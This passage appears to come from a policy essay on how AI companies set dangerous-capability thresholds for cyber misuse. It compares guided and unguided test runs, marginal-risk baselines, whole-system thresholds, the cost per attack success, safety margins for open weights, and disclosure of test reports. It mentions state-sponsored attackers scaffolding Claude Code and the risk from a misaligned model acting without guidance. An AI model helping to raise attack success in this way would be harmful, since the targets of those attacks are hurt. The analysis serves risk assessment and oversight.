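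The best reply is to compare the result with what the same misuser could do without the model. If an expert who knows where to look succeeds 60% of the time with the model, the model adds little when the expert's success rate alone is 55%, but a great deal when it is 5%. The test result is 60% in both cases, so a company that relies on guided runs also needs a human comparison group.

### Counting only unguided runs

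OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is the clearest example of the unguided rule. It allows scaffolds, so the hypothetical model would cross the threshold at 35%.

The argument for the rule is that a model that needs expert guidance can do only as much damage as the available experts have time for. An expert can guide only a few attacks at a time, while software that needs no guidance can attack thousands of targets at once. The rule also fits the risk from a misaligned model, which nobody would be guiding. OpenAI separately studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause severe harm.

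The rule can miss the risk from groups that have experts. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in 2025. Such a group could also hire someone who knows the target. A model that scores 2% alone and 60% with a hint could be very useful to that group, yet a company that counted only unguided runs in a simple scaffold would add no safeguards.

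OpenAI can answer this objection because it also has a lower threshold. Helped results can count toward its High level, and the stricter wording only determines whether a model needs the additional safeguards of the Critical level. That answer would not work for a law or company policy with a single threshold for autonomous attacks.

### Counting only what the model adds

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks considered how much risk their models added beyond that from competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. This added risk, called marginal risk, depends on the baseline, which is the situation without the new model.

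The six companies use the comparison in different ways. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a new model could stay below the threshold if a similar one already existed. OpenAI and Anthropic used the comparison later, to decide whether they could weaken their safeguards because a competitor had released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Williams and colleagues were describing Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a separate appendix on competitors.

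There is a good case for comparing a new model with the previous one. If anyone can download the previous model and succeed 33% of the time, restricting the new one only reduces a misuser's chance of success from 35% to 33%. If both models are tested with the same scaffold, the scaffold alone can't explain the difference in their results. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the total risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate.

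A small difference is hard to measure, however. With 100 runs per model, the 2-point gap would have a standard error of almost 7 points. Testers would need about 8,800 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

The result also depends on how large an increase the company allows, which the table assumes is 25 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the AI companies' approach with a stricter principle from European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB. Under GAMAB, a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If the 2-point increase were real, the new model would fail that test.

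The most serious problem is that small increases add up. If a model succeeds in 33% of runs and each of ten successors adds two percentage points, the tenth will succeed in 53%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. They also point out that an airline using the same reasoning could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

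A fixed baseline solves this problem. Suppose attackers with only older tools succeed 1% of the time. The new model then adds 34 points and its predecessor added 32, so both exceed the limit. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) compares AI with traditional attack methods. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that companies are inconsistent about which they mean.

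Using a fixed baseline means giving up part of the original argument, because a company may then have to restrict a model whose capabilities are already freely available. A company could use both comparisons, since the fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous and the comparison with current models is better for estimating how much a safeguard would achieve.

Even for that second purpose, the baseline should be what misusers can actually get. If the previous model runs only on the company's computers, behind strong safeguards, most misusers can't use it to reach the 33% success rate. Releasing the new model without safeguards would then raise their chance of success by far more than two points. With a competitor's model, the company would also have to estimate from outside how capable that model is and how strong its safeguards are. Williams and colleagues doubt that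 companies can do this reliably. They note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still determining whether its own model needed them.

### Setting thresholds for the whole system

Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that testing models before release is becoming less adequate because more improvement now happens outside the model. They distinguish gains from extra computing while a model runs, from scaffolds and other additions to the system, and from restricted assets such as classified data. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model matched OpenAI's o3-mini using a technique that combines many attempts. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

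Fort makes a version of the same argument about AI security, holding that the competitive advantage lies in the system. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) applies the idea to documentation by proposing "system cards" that describe the whole AI system, not just the model.

The whole-system rule can catch a danger that a test at release would miss. Suppose the previous model scored 3% when it came out a year ago, so the company added no safeguards. Someone then published the scaffold that raises its score to 33%. The model hasn't changed, and a company that only tests new models would have no reason to test it again.

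Goemans and colleagues want rules for systems in addition to rules for models. One objection they discuss is that the model still limits what a scaffold can do, and many of the most impressive systems use leading models. They accept this, but reply that better scaffolds increase the number of people who can do something dangerous, even if the strongest models still set the upper limit.

The other objection is practical, since regulators can't test every system that countless companies and individuals build on top of models. Goemans and colleagues propose concentrating on the few systems that are much more capable than the model inside them, such as an advanced coding agent, and giving their providers some responsibility for testing and safeguards. They acknowledge that these providers are hard to identify.

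This approach works better for a company that sells an agent than for a volunteer who publishes a free scaffold. The volunteer may have no money for testing, and once other people have copied the scaffold, nobody can withdraw it. The model's developer is often better placed to act, provided it still controls access to the model. Cloud companies could also watch for unusual computing use, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would always stand out, and see serious privacy problems with inspecting what customers do.

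### Who can supply the guidance, and at what cost

A company choosing between these rules should first ask who could provide the help used in its tests. Almost anyone can supply a published description of a flaw, so results guided by one are realistic. Only a few people can give a hint that requires years of experience with one program, but they may still matter a great deal because a hostile government might employ them. Restricted assets, such as classified data, are an extreme case because a developer without access to them may be unable to test how much a model gains from them.

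The cost of the help matters as well. Suppose that each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and that guidance for one target costs *g*. If a misuser pays for the guidance once and then repeats runs until one succeeds, the expected cost is

*c*/*p* + *g*

Suppose a run costs $20 in the simple scaffold and $60 in the public scaffold, and an expert needs a week, costing $4,000, to work out where to look.

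| Method | Calculation | Expected cost of one success |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided, simple scaffold | $20 / 0.02 | $1,000 |
| Unguided, public scaffold | $60 / 0.35 | About $171 |
| Guided by the expert | $20 / 0.60 + $4,000 | About $4,033 |
| Guided by a free public description | $20 / 0.60 | About $33 |

The expert's guidance gives the highest success rate per run but also costs the most. The simple scaffold succeeds in only 2% of runs, but a misuser could get a success for a quarter of what the guided attack costs. This assumes, as before, that the misuser can recognise a success and that the 2% applies to every target. Even so, a threshold based on success rate per run can badly misrepresent the danger. A threshold based on cost per success, for a named type of misuser, would be more informative.

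Automating the guidance can remove the cost of the expert. Suppose the program has 50 parts and a cheap scan narrows them down to five, one of which contains the flaw. Running the model once on each of the five costs $100 in total. If a run on the right part succeeds 60% of the time, a success costs about $167 on average, plus the scan. The scaffold now supplies the hint that seemed to require an expert. Replications that started from Anthropic's published flaws suggest that scaffolds can already do some of this narrowing, at least within a file. Testers should therefore discount a guided result only if they have tried to produce the guidance automatically and failed.

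For misuse, these considerations favour the realistic-misuser rule, with help limited to what the misuser could obtain. For autonomous action, the unguided rule is better, but testers should use the strongest scaffold they can find. An unguided run should still include the tools a real attacker would have.

### Why public weights need a larger margin

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't add safeguards to other people's copies. Those people can train their copies further and use them in scaffolds that didn't exist at release.

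The margin should therefore depend on how long the developer must rely on the original test. Suppose the threshold is a 25% success rate, and better scaffolds raise a model's success rate by about two points every three months. A company that runs the model itself and retests it every three months needs a margin of about two points, so it should act at 23%. If it publishes the weights and expects people to use them for two years, it needs a margin of about 16 points and should act at 9%.

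Real improvements are less regular. Goemans and colleagues think that gains from extra compute are easier to forecast than gains from scaffolds, which may arrive suddenly when someone finds a better design. In the invented case, one public scaffold added 33 points, which neither margin would have covered. A developer that releases open weights may therefore need a wide margin even if scaffolds have improved slowly so far, because it can't correct an underestimate later.

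The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. A developer may argue that publishing a model adds little because a similar one is already public. That can be true at release but no longer hold a year later if the new model benefits more from better scaffolds. Testers can look for signs of this by running both models in several scaffolds of increasing quality. If the performance gap widens as the scaffolds improve, a small gap in an old scaffold is poor evidence of how the models will compare in future ones.

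### What test reports should disclose

People who disagree about which results should count can still agree on what to publish. If the company in the invented case reported only "35%", supporters of the other rules would lack the figures they need. If it published all four scores, along with the scaffold, budget and number of runs used for each, readers could apply any of the rules.

The 13-item checklist from Gringras and Salahshoor is one published proposal for such disclosure. They designed it partly because existing standards for medical AI studies don't cover the most common kind of test, in which researchers try an ordinary model on an applied task. They want journals to enforce the checklist and funders to require it as a condition of grants. They also want funders to provide access to models, since researchers may not be able to afford the strongest ones.

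Their argument for reporting every setting is that small losses can multiply. If each of nine settings independently reduces a model's performance to 95% of what it could be, the model retains

0.95^9 ≈ 0.63

or 63% of its potential performance. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so this is an illustration and not a correction that readers can apply to a score.

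Several organisations already follow parts of the published proposals.

| Proposal | Who already does some of it |
|---|---|
| State the help and access the model had | OpenAI says that its ExploitBench scores for Astra reflect special access for security work, not the default product |
| Report several levels of help | Cybench, CyberGym and BountyBench |
| Equalise budgets | Cybench gave four scaffolds the same limits on steps and tokens |
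| Give false alarms and failed runs | Fort published repeated runs and false alarms on repaired code, and Semgrep's later benchmark reports both misses and false alarms |
| Retest when scaffolds improve | OpenAI commits to reassessing its tests as needed |

Testers can give every model and scaffold the same series of budgets and publish the score at each. Testing only at a small budget may miss what a model could do for a wealthy attacker, while a single large budget may not show how expensive the attack is. They should also publish the number of false alarms at each budget, because a scaffold can find more real flaws simply by reporting more suspicions.

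Publishing a detailed prompt or scaffold from a security test might help an attacker. Testers can usually describe the type of help without publishing the details. For example, the statement "The model received the name of the file and no other information" lets readers interpret the score without revealing anything about the flaw. Outside evaluators could check the confidential details.

Retesting is the hardest proposal to implement, because somebody has to notice when scaffolds improve. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and new research, and work with outside organisations that see how people misuse models. A developer could also decide in advance when to retest. If its safety margin is five points, for instance, it could rerun its dangerous-capability tests whenever a public scaffold raises any of its models' scores on a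 related benchmark by at least five points. The benchmark would be only a rough guide to performance on the dangerous task, but running it costs much less than repeating the full assessment for every new scaffold.
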